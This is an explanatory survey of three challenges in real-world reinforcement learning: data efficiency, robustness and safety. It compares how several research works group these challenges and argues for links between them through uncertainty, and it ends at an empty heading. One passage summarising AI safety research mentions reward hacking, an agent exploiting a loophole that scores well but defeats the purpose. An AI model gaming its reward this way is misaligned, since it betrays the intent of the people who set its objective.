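# Data efficiency, robustness and safety in real-world reinforcement learning

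## What are the three challenges, and what makes an environment real?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a numerical score, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. The method has produced programs that play Atari games, Go and chess at a superhuman level, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control fusion reactors. Curi (2022), in the ETH Zurich doctoral dissertation *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that these successes relied on a simulator, because collecting data in the real world is usually difficult or expensive.

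Learning without a good simulator poses three main challenges. The program has to learn from few trials (data efficiency), what it learns has to keep working when conditions differ from those in training (robustness), and it has to avoid doing damage, even while it is still bad at the task (safety).

### The learning loop

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. The agent picks an *action*, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The environment's *dynamics*, which may be partly random, determine how the state changes in response to an action. An *episode* is one run from a starting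 state to an end, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode.

Written out, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The discount factor γ is a number of at most 1. Below 1 it makes later rewards count for less; at 1 the sum is the plain total. The formula asks for an expected value because the starting state, the policy and the dynamics can all involve chance.

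Most reinforcement learning algorithms repeat the same cycle, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step. The agent observes the state, applies an action, and records the next state and the reward. After one or more steps, it uses the recorded transitions to update its policy and acts again. Two features of this cycle cause most of the trouble later on. First, the agent's behaviour determines which data it gets, so a policy that never brakes hard yields no data about hard braking. Second, to find better actions, the agent has to try some whose results it cannot yet predict instead of using ones it already knows to be good. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

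### Simulators and real systems

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes training in a simulator as having effectively unlimited data, no consequences for poor actions, and clean, often deterministic dynamics. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a longer follow-up with experiments, adds that the agent in a simulator sees the whole system and that nothing delays its actions.

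Real systems lack these conveniences, and many lack all of them to some degree. Often only one copy of the system exists, which rules out the standard technique of speeding up training by running many copies in parallel. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a walking controller that learned this way across thousands of simulated robots. Real systems also can't run faster than real time, and some allow only one decision an hour, as in an industrial plant, or one every few months, as in a drug therapy. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that two-legged robots usually need tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware.

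Physical trials can also change the robot. In *The Open Ant* (2026), the robot gradually wore holes in its feet during training, so the body the policy controlled was changing as the policy learned. A simulated robot that falls over returns to its starting position without help, whereas somebody may have to pick up a real one. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) notes that each physical attempt takes robot time and human attention and causes wear. Much of the state is also hidden. A plant may have no sensor for the wear in a joint or the build-up inside a pipe, so the agent observes these only as noise or as a gradual change in how the machine behaves.

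In this literature, whether an environment is real depends more on how expensive a trial is and whether its effects can be undone than on whether the environment is physical. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count recommender systems, which are pure software, among their real systems. They also stress that the agent has no separate training environment and learns on the same system that has to do the work, so it must perform tolerably from early on.

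Simulators can relieve the shortage of data for some systems, most notably walking robots. Nearly all modern research on robot locomotion trains in simulation first and then moves to hardware. But the 2019 paper describes the cooling plant of a data centre and the handling of soft objects as too complex to model properly, and the assembly of arbitrary objects as too varied to model case by case. Training in simulation also makes robustness matter more, because even a good simulator differs from the real system and a policy can exploit the difference. In early experiments with *The Open Ant*, policies took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulator instead of learning behaviour that carried over to the robot.

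### Three challenges and their measures

Curi takes three of the nine challenges listed in the 2019 paper and illustrates them with a car that has to learn to brake. Testing a car is expensive, so the agent should need few trials. The car must stop in any weather and under different loads, even as its tyres and brakes wear, and no training programme can include every combination of these conditions. A failed trial can also end in a collision. The example serves only as motivation, since Curi's experiments do not involve cars, but it shows how one policy must meet all three demands at once.

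**Data efficiency** means reaching a required performance with few interactions with the real system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure it as the smallest amount of data that gets the agent over a chosen threshold:

$$J^{\text{eff}}=\min |\mathcal{D}_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad R(\text{Train}(\mathcal{D}_i))>R_{\min}.$$

$\mathcal{D}_i$ is a set of recorded experience, $\text{Train}(\mathcal{D}_i)$ is the policy that the algorithm produces from it, $R$ is that policy's return, and $R_{\min}$ is the threshold. A lower number is better. The ranking of two algorithms can depend on the threshold, since one may reach a modest return quickly but never reach a high one.

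The measure also doesn't reflect how the agent behaved while learning. The 2020 follow-up therefore used a form of *regret*, the return lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. It added up the shortfall of every episode before the agent settled at the best known level, then divided the total by the best policy's average return. The result is measured in episodes, so a regret of 500 means that the agent lost as much return while learning as the best policy would earn in 500 episodes. This is closer to what a plant owner cares about, but neither measure includes wear on parts or the time a person spends resetting the robot.

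**Robustness** means keeping acceptable performance when the dynamics differ from those the agent assumed or met in training. To measure it, the experimenter runs the policy in a set $P$ of $N$ test environments, each with some perturbation (more friction, a longer limb, a delay, a noisier sensor), and averages the return:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbb{E}^{p}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

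Beside this average stands the worst case, which keeps only the lowest value over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics:

$$J^{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}^{p}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

A policy's average and worst-case scores can differ widely. A policy that earns 100 in nine test environments and nothing in the tenth has an average of 90 and a worst case of zero. In a factory where the controller has to work on every robot, the worst case is what matters. But policies trained for the worst case tend to be overly conservative, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. Both scores also depend heavily on the set of test environments, which the experimenter chooses by judgement. A policy can score well on every friction value in the test and still fail on a perturbation that the experimenter didn't think to include.

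Some evidence supports this worry. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies under normal conditions on four simulated tasks. One was swinging up a pole on a cart, and the others were making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Once training had converged, they changed physical parameters such as the length of the pole, the friction of the ground or the damping of the joints, and in many instances the policy failed completely. A high return after training is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work under similar conditions, though these simulations don't measure how often a real machine drifts that far.

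**Safety** here means respecting constraints on states and actions, while the agent is still learning as well as afterwards. Typical constraints are a ceiling on a temperature, a limit on contact force, a minimum battery charge, or a distance to keep from obstacles. For each constraint $j$ out of $K$, a cost $c_j(s,a)$ registers a violation, and the measure is a list of counts:

$$J^{\text{safety}}_{j}(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_j(s_t,a_t),\qquad j=1,\dots,K.$$

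For example, the 2020 follow-up sets three constraints for the cart-and-pole task: the cart must stay within a stretch of track, its acceleration must stay below a limit, and the pole must not turn too fast when it is nearly upright. The paper counts violations of each constraint separately because a single total could stay flat while the cart stopped leaving the track and began to accelerate too hard.

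They also want the counts reported throughout training, because some algorithms break constraints while they learn and end with a policy that respects them. That is fine in a simulator, but with the car, the collisions have already happened. Still, a count is a crude measure because it treats all violations alike, so brushing against an obstacle can add as much to it as driving into the obstacle at speed.

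### Learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

*Model-based* reinforcement learning can save trials on the real system. The agent learns a predictive model of the system's dynamics from its data and uses the model to choose or train its policy. Curi describes two alternating phases. In the first, the agent runs its current policy on the real system for an episode, adds the recorded transitions to its data, and fits the model to everything collected so far. In the second, it improves the policy on transitions simulated with the model, which takes computing time but causes no wear on the real system. An ordinary simulator is also a model in this sense, but it is written by engineers instead of learned. *Model-free* methods improve the policy from recorded experience without learning to predict what the environment will do.

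A learned model makes errors for two reasons. Curi writes the dynamics as $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t$, where $f$ is a fixed but unknown function and $\omega_t$ is random noise. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the noise, and more data do not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing $f$, and it shrinks as relevant data come in. If a car brakes repeatedly on the same wet road, its stopping distance varies a little each time, and that variation is aleatoric. If the car has only ever braked on dry asphalt, its uncertainty about ice is epistemic. Curi's central thesis is that an agent has to plan with its epistemic uncertainty to meet the three challenges, and that averaging the two kinds together fails in many situations.

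The line between randomness and missing knowledge is less fixed than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people would call pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models in general, since a model that tracks more variables can explain variation that a simpler one has to treat as noise. For example, some of a car's stopping distances would seem less random if the car had a sensor for road temperature.

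The word "relevant" in the definition also matters, because more data doesn't always reduce an agent's uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a small case with two places to observe an outcome. A fair coin flip decides the outcome at the first, and a hidden bit fixes it at the second. The agent's uncertainty about the bit is epistemic by any reasonable standard, yet no amount of data from the first place reduces it, while a single observation at the second removes it. Similarly, further stops on dry asphalt may teach the braking car nothing about ice. A data-efficient agent therefore has to choose where to collect data, and on a real system, collecting it somewhere new is also dangerous.

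### Stated constraints and right ones

Safety as defined above takes the constraints as given. It doesn't cover whether those constraints are the right ones, or whether the reward describes what people actually want. The 2019 paper lists safety constraints as one challenge and reward functions that are unspecified or have several competing objectives as another. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and when an agent improves one metric they discover others that they also needed to protect. Operators also often take constraints for granted and never write them down.

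The 2020 follow-up mixed the reward for the task with a reward for each satisfied constraint, using a weight α between 0 and 1. As α rose, the agents quickly took the constraints into account, but when it rose too far, they got worse at the task itself. An operator can see from the curves how much task performance each setting gives up, but still has to decide which setting is right. People also have to decide which constraints to include. A car that never hits anything, but brakes so violently that it injures its passengers, counts as perfectly safe if nobody thought to limit its deceleration.

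## Where does the list of three come from?

Curi describes data efficiency, robustness and safety as three central challenges outlined by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues in 2019. The 2019 list has nine items. Limited data and safety constraints are two of them, but robustness comes up within an item about hidden and changing conditions. The set of three is therefore Curi's own selection, and other researchers have grouped the same difficulties differently.

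### Earlier lists

Todd Hester, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had already published a shorter list for robots. *TEXPLORE* (Hester and Stone, 2012) lists four properties that a learning algorithm needs to work on a broad range of robots. The algorithm must learn from very few samples, handle continuous states (such as a speed, as opposed to a square on a game board), cope with unknown delays in sensors and motors, and compute fast enough to keep acting in real time.

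TEXPLORE is also the name of their algorithm, which has a component for each property. It learns a model of the dynamics with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and explores only the states that look promising. The trees contain small linear models to handle continuous quantities. The model also takes the last few actions as inputs so that it can account for delays, and the algorithm learns and plans in the background so that an action is always ready. Hester and Stone tested it on an autonomous car learning to control its speed, and agents with all the components earned more reward than agents that lacked any one of them. Their list describes what robots need, but it also matches what TEXPLORE can do.

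Neither safety nor robustness is among the four. Both appear in a list from AI safety research, a field that studies how AI systems cause harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems and sorted them by what goes wrong:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective. This leads to negative side effects and to reward hacking, where the agent finds a loophole that scores well but defeats the purpose.
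- The objective is right but too expensive to check often, which creates the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system acts badly because it learned from too little data or with an inadequate model. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training) belong here.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, which is a failure of safe exploration. It might also use harsh cleaning materials in an office because they worked well on a factory floor, which is a failure under distributional shift.

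The diagnosis in the last bullet comes close to Curi's. Amodei and colleagues write that such a system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs, so its mistakes come from what it doesn't know. Data efficiency isn't one of their five problems, and they are wary of some methods for exploring quickly, because common strategies choose actions at random or assume the best about unexplored ones, and make no attempt to avoid danger. They point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

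Robustness and safety also have an older history in control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes two classical approaches. Adaptive control adjusts the controller's parameters while the machine runs. Robust control uses one controller, fixed in advance, that must keep the machine stable under every disturbance within a stated bound. Both usually start from an engineer's model of the machine. Reinforcement learning generally works without one, so it must learn about the system from data.

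### The nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew on physical plants, software systems and services that interact with people. In their 2019 order, the nine challenges are:

1. Learning offline, from fixed logs that another controller produced.
2. Learning on the real system from limited samples.
3. Continuous state and action spaces with many dimensions.
4. Safety constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, violate.
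5. Partial observability, meaning that the agent doesn't see the whole state, which can look like drift or randomness.
6. Reward functions that are unspecified, combine several objectives or have to account for risk.
7. Operators who want policies they can understand.
8. Choosing actions in real time, at the rate the system needs them.
9. Large or unknown delays in actuators, sensors or rewards.

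The list of nine challenges includes all four of Hester and Stone's properties. In the 2020 follow-up, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues kept the same nine but moved limited samples to the top and offline logs down to eighth. They also called the challenges independent, which is hard to reconcile with Curi's view that three of them share one kind of uncertainty. In 2019, however, they had already noted that some remedies overlap. They thought learned models could help with limited samples, robustness, explainability and the evaluation of a policy from logs. They also considered ensembles, which are several models trained on the same task, useful for both limited samples and robustness.

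Robustness comes up under partial observability because hidden variables, such as the wear in a joint, can make a system behave differently from one day or one machine to the next. The paper discusses three remedies:

- The designer can train the policy for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics.
- Domain randomisation trains the policy across many randomly varied environments.
- With system identification, the agent works out during operation which environment it is in and adjusts its behaviour.

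Curi's reading has some support in the text. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention "robust performance" among the challenges missing from Hester and Stone's older list. They also use the worst-case score to evaluate the reward challenge.

But whether one calls the problem hidden state or robustness matters. An agent can try to infer a hidden variable. For example, a car that tracks its last few stops could estimate how worn its brakes are and brake earlier. Curi instead asks for a policy that performs reliably in the worst case. That protects the car when conditions change without warning, but it may also make the car brake too cautiously on a dry road with new tyres.

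### How nine became three

Curi's selection leaves out offline logs, unclear rewards, explainability, real-time inference and delays. Large state and action spaces remain a background requirement, since the dissertation aims for algorithms that scale with neural networks. The three selected challenges each have their own chapter and algorithm, and all three algorithms plan with the epistemic uncertainty of a learned dynamics model. Most of the omitted challenges have less to do with such a model, which may explain the selection.

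Unclear rewards are the most obvious example of a problem that a model doesn't solve. A model may predict that a car will stop within thirty metres, but the designer can't learn from that prediction whether the passengers would prefer a gentler stop. A model helps somewhat with explainability, because an operator can look at the sequence of states the agent expects, but researchers still need to test whether people understand the policy.

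A learned model can make real-time inference harder. Hester and Stone give the example of PILCO, a model-based method that learns from very little data. On a physical cart-and-pole system, it needed ten minutes of computation for every 2.5 seconds of interaction. A very data-efficient method can therefore still be too slow for a machine that has to keep learning while it runs.

Delays are a stranger omission, given Curi's example of a car that learns to brake. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' first example of a delay is Hester and Stone's vehicle, whose braking system responded with a significant lag. The omission may not matter much for brakes, since the designer can add recent actions to the model's inputs, as in TEXPLORE. It matters more when the reward arrives late. It may take weeks for a recommender system to receive feedback on whether a user liked an item, and by then it has made many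 other recommendations.

Offline logs are the exception, because they are closely tied to epistemic uncertainty. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, explain that an agent restricted to old data can't reduce its uncertainty by trying things out. Designers therefore keep its policy close to the behaviour in the logs or penalise it for entering states that the logs barely cover. Logs also matter for safety because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, those of a real system probably contain very few safety violations, so a model trained on them has few examples of the events it most needs to predict. Curi's thesis could easily have included this challenge, but probably left it out because it studies agents that collect new data after each round of learning.

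Curi's three challenges also fit an expensive machine or a patient much better than they fit some other systems that this literature counts as real. In the 2020 follow-up, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues match their nine challenges to a robot that handles objects, a program that assists doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and a recommender system. Limited samples, safety constraints and partial observability all apply to the robot and the medical program. For the recommender system, they mention neither limited samples nor safety constraints. Its difficulties include millions of possible actions, slow reactions from users, and no way to observe what a user is thinking.

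### Other ways to group the challenges

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) also lists three properties an agent should have: sample efficiency (learning fast, with few failed episodes), generalisation (still earning a high reward in environments similar to the training one) and out-of-distribution detection (flagging states it hasn't learned to handle).

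Amodei and colleagues treated generalisation and detection as one problem, in which a system under distributional shift should often perform well and should know when it is performing badly. Charpentier and colleagues give a good reason to measure the two separately. No agent can generalise to every new environment, so its uncertainty ought to be higher wherever it fails to generalise. If two agents brake equally badly on ice, one that recognises that the road is unfamiliar can hand over to a person, but one that is fully confident can't. The robustness scores in the 2019 paper would be the same for both agents, because they only record the reward.

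Charpentier and colleagues, like Curi, use the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but they apply it to predicted rewards, and their agents are model-free. This weakens the link between the list and model-based learning, since uncertainty can connect the items on such a list even when the agent never learns to predict the next state. However, their list has no safety constraints, and an agent that predicts only rewards cannot directly check whether an action will take it off the road.

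Badings and colleagues come closest to Curi's account in a position paper. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a car whose mass is only known to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. They see no justification for assigning probabilities to the possible masses without evidence about which are more likely. The designer can instead treat them as a set and plan for the worst one to make the policy robust. Planning for the best case leads the agent to explore the most uncertain parts of the system, which can reduce the data it needs.

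They are more cautious about safety. They write that a robust approach may not be enough to capture what the user wants when the agent must avoid certain catastrophic events, and they point to "shields" that block risky actions outright. A policy with the best possible worst-case return can still break a constraint if the return doesn't reflect it. The same uncertainty affects both robustness and safety, but addressing one doesn't necessarily address the other.

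Brunke and colleagues name five hurdles to using reinforcement learning on real robots. One of them, learning robust policies from limited samples, combines two of Curi's challenges. The others are large continuous state and action spaces, the stability and convergence of the learning algorithm, the interpretability of the policy, and provable safety guarantees. Safety is the main goal in their account, and data help by reducing uncertainty, so the controller can be less conservative. They say that safety comes down to "knowing what is not known" and allowing for it cautiously. Their position is very close to that of Curi's thesis, but they reached it a year earlier and from a control perspective.

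In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) keep robustness and safety but replace data efficiency with generalisability. They describe their three requirements as strongly interconnected, but they organise the survey by the parts of the decision problem (observations, actions, dynamics and rewards) and by whether a failure occurs in training or in deployment, rather than around uncertainty. They leave four questions for future work, including how the three requirements relate to one another.

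The word "robustness" also means different things in the two lists. Both use a self-driving car as an example. Curi treats braking in different weather as a matter of robustness, while Xu and colleagues count driving in different weather as generalisation. Their examples of robustness include an attacker who tampers with the camera or the actuators. A policy could therefore pass a test of robustness in one sense without being tested in the other.

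### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still rank scarce data among the main challenges, but they don't agree that the challenges share a cause. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) lists five obstacles for physical robots: the need for too many samples, safety and stability, the gap between simulation and reality, sparse or delayed rewards, and poor generalisation. Robustness falls under two of these, since a policy may fail because the simulator was wrong or because the robot has worn down since training.

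They also give each obstacle its own remedies. They suggest model-based learning, human demonstrations and the reuse of old data to save samples. They suggest constraints, filters that enforce operating limits, and human supervision for safety, and domain randomisation and system identification for the simulation gap. They are cataloguing practical methods more than arguing against Curi, but their list shows that engineers can work on all three challenges without treating them as one problem.

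In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce the list to two challenges. The agent can't interact extensively with its environment or with an accurate simulator, and the environment changes so much that people have to revise the learning algorithm before they deploy it again. They contrast this with an agent that beat champion players at the racing game *Gran Turismo*. It trained entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy, which worked partly because the simulator was accurate and the basic rules of the problem stayed the same between races.

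Their survey focuses on systems that interact with people, such as a phone app that decides when to send someone a health prompt. Each user provides only limited interactions, and data from earlier users may not fit a new one. If the app sends prompts at bad moments, the user may delete it. Gazi and colleagues treat harm mainly as a reason data are scarce, because the agent can't explore freely when it might hurt, burden or drive away the person it is supposed to help.

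Gazi and colleagues also consider a kind of change that the robustness in Curi's list doesn't cover. Within a few years, new devices may measure different things, which would add new variables to the state. A policy trained for the worst case over a set of dynamics has no protection against this, because every member of the set describes the old variables. Gazi and colleagues instead propose a cycle in which the agent learns while it is deployed, and researchers analyse the recorded data and use the results to design the next deployment. Learning from logs, which Curi leaves out, is central to this cycle.

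The table compares the ten works. They aren't a systematic sample, but all except Hester and Stone's include some way of coping with changed conditions, under names such as distributional shift, partial observability, generalisation and redeployment. So the challenge that Curi had to name himself is also the most widely shared among them.

| Work | Year | Challenges or properties named | What unites them |
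|---|---|---|---|
| Hester and Stone | 2012 | Few samples, continuous states, delays, real-time action | The needs of a robot that learns while it runs |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift | Accidents; for the last two, too little data or an inadequate model |
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | 2019 | The nine challenges listed above | Obstacles to use on real systems |
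| Brunke and colleagues | 2021 | Large continuous spaces, stable learning, robust policies from limited samples, interpretability, safety guarantees | Safe control when the dynamics are uncertain |
| Curi | 2022 | Data efficiency, robustness, safety | Epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics |
| Charpentier and colleagues | 2022 | Sample efficiency, generalisation, detection of unfamiliar states | Both kinds of uncertainty about predicted rewards |
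| Xu and colleagues | 2022 | Robustness, safety, generalisability | Trustworthiness, by part of the decision problem and stage of use |
| Badings and colleagues | 2023 | Sample efficiency, robustness and safety, as aims of modelling uncertainty | The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty |
| Ter and colleagues | 2025 | Sample inefficiency, safety and stability, simulation gap, sparse or delayed rewards, generalisation | Deployment on physical robots |
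| Gazi and colleagues | 2026 | Limited interaction, changes that force redeployment | Systems that interact with people |

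## Why are the three challenges linked?

Data efficiency, robustness and safety seem to be linked, so an engineer may not be able to choose a remedy for each and simply combine them. Each test drive of Curi's braking car, for example, provides data but also risks a crash. The three main arguments for a link all have exceptions.

### More trials give more chances to fail

On a real system, every sample requires the machine to carry out an action. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls every interaction exploratory, because an agent that is unsure of the dynamics can't be certain what any action will do. An agent that needs more data therefore has more chances to fail.

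Suppose that 2% of trials end in a collision. An agent that needs 1,000 trials to learn will have 20 collisions on average, and its chance of having none is about one in 600 million. An agent that needs 50 trials will have one on average, with a 36% chance of none. Using a twentieth of the data cuts the expected damage by the same factor, but learning still isn't safe. For a 95% chance of completing 50 trials without a collision, the collision rate would have to drop to about one in a thousand.

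The example assumes that both agents fail equally often, which is doubtful. If trial $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the expected number of failures over $n$ trials is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

Data efficiency reduces $n$, but it can raise the probabilities, since an agent may learn quickly by trying riskier actions. A fast learner that crashed in 40% of its 50 trials would also have 20 collisions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes this problem in methods that reuse old experience and explore actively. These methods need fewer samples, but they can enter risky areas because their exploration has no safety limit. The probabilities also tend to fall as an agent improves, so a slow learner's last few hundred trials may add few collisions.

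Avoiding failures can save data. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), methods that block unsafe actions needed 30–60% fewer samples to reach a safety threshold on two simple tasks, balancing a pendulum and following another car. The agent wasted fewer trials on unsafe runs. These savings apply to reaching the safety threshold, and an agent may still need many more trials to perform the task well.

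### Cautious agents collect narrow data

The second argument is that caution can make an agent less robust. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that an agent on a real system can't explore aggressively, so its data may cover very little of the state space. A model trained on that data is unreliable in the rest of the space, and a policy that depends on the model may fail there. In Curi's example, the car might learn to brake hard and never try anything else. It would then have little data on gentle braking, which it may need on a slippery road.

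Vignola and colleagues tested what happens when an agent ignores the uncertainty in its model. They used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. One agent checked its safety constraint against many plausible models of the dynamics. Another checked it only against the average prediction and broke the constraint in both tasks. This supports the claim that a model's errors can make a policy unsafe. But the experiment didn't vary how cautiously the agents collected their data, so it doesn't test the whole argument.

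Data can also be narrow for reasons other than caution, as with the car that has only braked on dry asphalt. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies for 30,000 episodes with no safety limit on exploration, then changed the physics, and many of the policies still failed. Bolder exploration under the training conditions would probably not have helped them much.

Those policies lacked experience of different conditions, and gaining it takes data too. In another experiment, the researchers changed one physical parameter at every episode during training. In the cart-and-pole task, they varied the length of the pole, which is normally 1.0. The narrowest range was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0. On all four tasks, a wider range slowed learning. This is more direct evidence of a link between robustness and data efficiency than the argument from caution, although the agents in this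 experiment had no constraints to respect.

Safe exploration doesn't always produce narrow data either. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, studied an agent that first explores without any reward and must later find a good policy for whatever reward it receives. It therefore needs broad data. They assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, with some room to spare. The agent then repeats four steps:

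1. It follows its current policy but occasionally takes a random action.
2. It updates its model and calculates an upper bound on the model's error.
3. It keeps only the policies whose predicted cost, plus the error bound, stays below the safety limit.
4. Among these, it chooses the policy about which the model is most uncertain.

They proved that, with high probability, this agent never breaks the constraint while exploring, and that it needs about as many samples as the best methods without constraints. However, this result depends on their definition of safety, which limits the expected cost of an episode. A risky action is therefore acceptable if it is rare enough, which would not be true under a rule that the car must never hit a pedestrian. They also note that zero violations cannot be guaranteed if the agent starts with no information about the system.

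### Safety margins can block the data that would shrink them

An uncertain agent has to leave a margin for error. Suppose a car's model predicts that stopping from a certain speed takes between 25 and 45 metres. To be safe, the car must brake 45 metres before an obstacle, even if 30 would be enough. A few stops from that speed would narrow the range, but if the road ahead is only 40 metres long, the car has to stay below that speed and can't make those stops.

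The usual solution is to expand exploration gradually. Stopping from one speed reduces the uncertainty about stopping from a slightly higher one, so the margin shrinks and the car can go a little faster. Vignola and colleagues use this approach in their method, which becomes less conservative as it collects data. But they show that the agent may be unable to reach some safe policies from the ones it starts with, and their guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Similarly, standing still on a bicycle is safe and riding at a steady speed is fairly safe, but a learner can't get from one to the other without passing through the wobbly speeds in between.

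There is also a mathematical result on how much data strict safety requires. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit. They want a policy whose return is within ε of the best. If the policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε, then ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

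$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This matches the minimum for the same problem without any constraint, so the constraint adds almost nothing. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number becomes

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With 100 steps per episode and a gap of 10, strict safety multiplies the bound by 100. Halving the gap to 5 multiplies it by 400. The reason is that the algorithm has to aim for a slightly stricter limit than the real one, to allow for its own errors. When few policies fit under the real limit, even a small tightening can rule out the good ones, so the algorithm needs very precise estimates.

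*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved a matching lower bound for a closely related problem, so no algorithm can avoid the extra data in the worst case. However, both of Liu and colleagues' guarantees concern the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. They cover the data needed to ensure that this final policy is safe, but not the data needed to avoid accidents during training.

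The best evidence against a general conflict between safety and learning comes from a very simple system. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found that enforcing safety on a sufficiently noisy system can provide "free exploration". Their system has a single state $x$ and a single control $u$:

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t,$$

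where $w_t$ is noise and the agent doesn't know $a$ or $b$. Without constraints, the standard controller sets $u_t=-Kx_t$ for some fixed number $K$. The next state is then $(a-bK)x_t+w_t$, so data from this controller reveal only the combination $a-bK$. A safe controller has to switch to a different rule near the boundary of the safe region. The switch produces data with a different relationship between $x$ and $u$, which helps separate $a$ from $b$.

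In the second part of the same work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) proved that the agent learns faster with a constraint than without one whenever the constraint affects the best controller. Over $T$ steps, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as in the unconstrained problem, whereas earlier guarantees for the constrained problem grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The proof is for a one-dimensional linear system, which is far simpler than a walking robot, but it shows that safety constraints do not always slow learning.

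### Robustness and safety interact too

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study policies that must satisfy a constraint even under the worst dynamics in a set. They point out that a policy that is safe in a simulator may violate its constraints in the real environment because the two differ. Safety under one model is therefore a weak guarantee unless the policy is also robust.

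They also found that combining the two requirements creates a difficulty that neither has alone. An agent that only has to be robust, or only has to respect a constraint, has a best policy that depends only on the current state (under a standard assumption about how the dynamics can vary). When the agent has to do both, the best action can also depend on earlier events in the episode. For example, two cars might approach the last corner in identical situations, except that one has used up most of its allowance for overheating the brakes. That car may have to act differently from the other. An engineer who solved the two problems separately and merged the solutions could miss this dependence on earlier events.

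### One challenge can be solved without the others

The three challenges are still distinct. A car that never leaves the garage respects every constraint in any weather, but it doesn't take anyone anywhere. A walking policy may become robust by falling thousands of times in simulation, where falls do no damage. Another policy might learn to walk on a smooth floor in a few trials, then fall on the first carpet.

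Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the balance between task reward and constraint satisfaction. In their cart-and-pole task, a cart that stands still with its pole hanging down satisfies all three constraints, so if the reward counted only constraints, doing nothing would earn the maximum.

The sweep shows that safety conflicts with task performance. It doesn't show whether safety conflicts with data efficiency or robustness, because the researchers measured the results after training had converged and didn't test the cautious policies under changed dynamics.

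### What happened when researchers combined the difficulties

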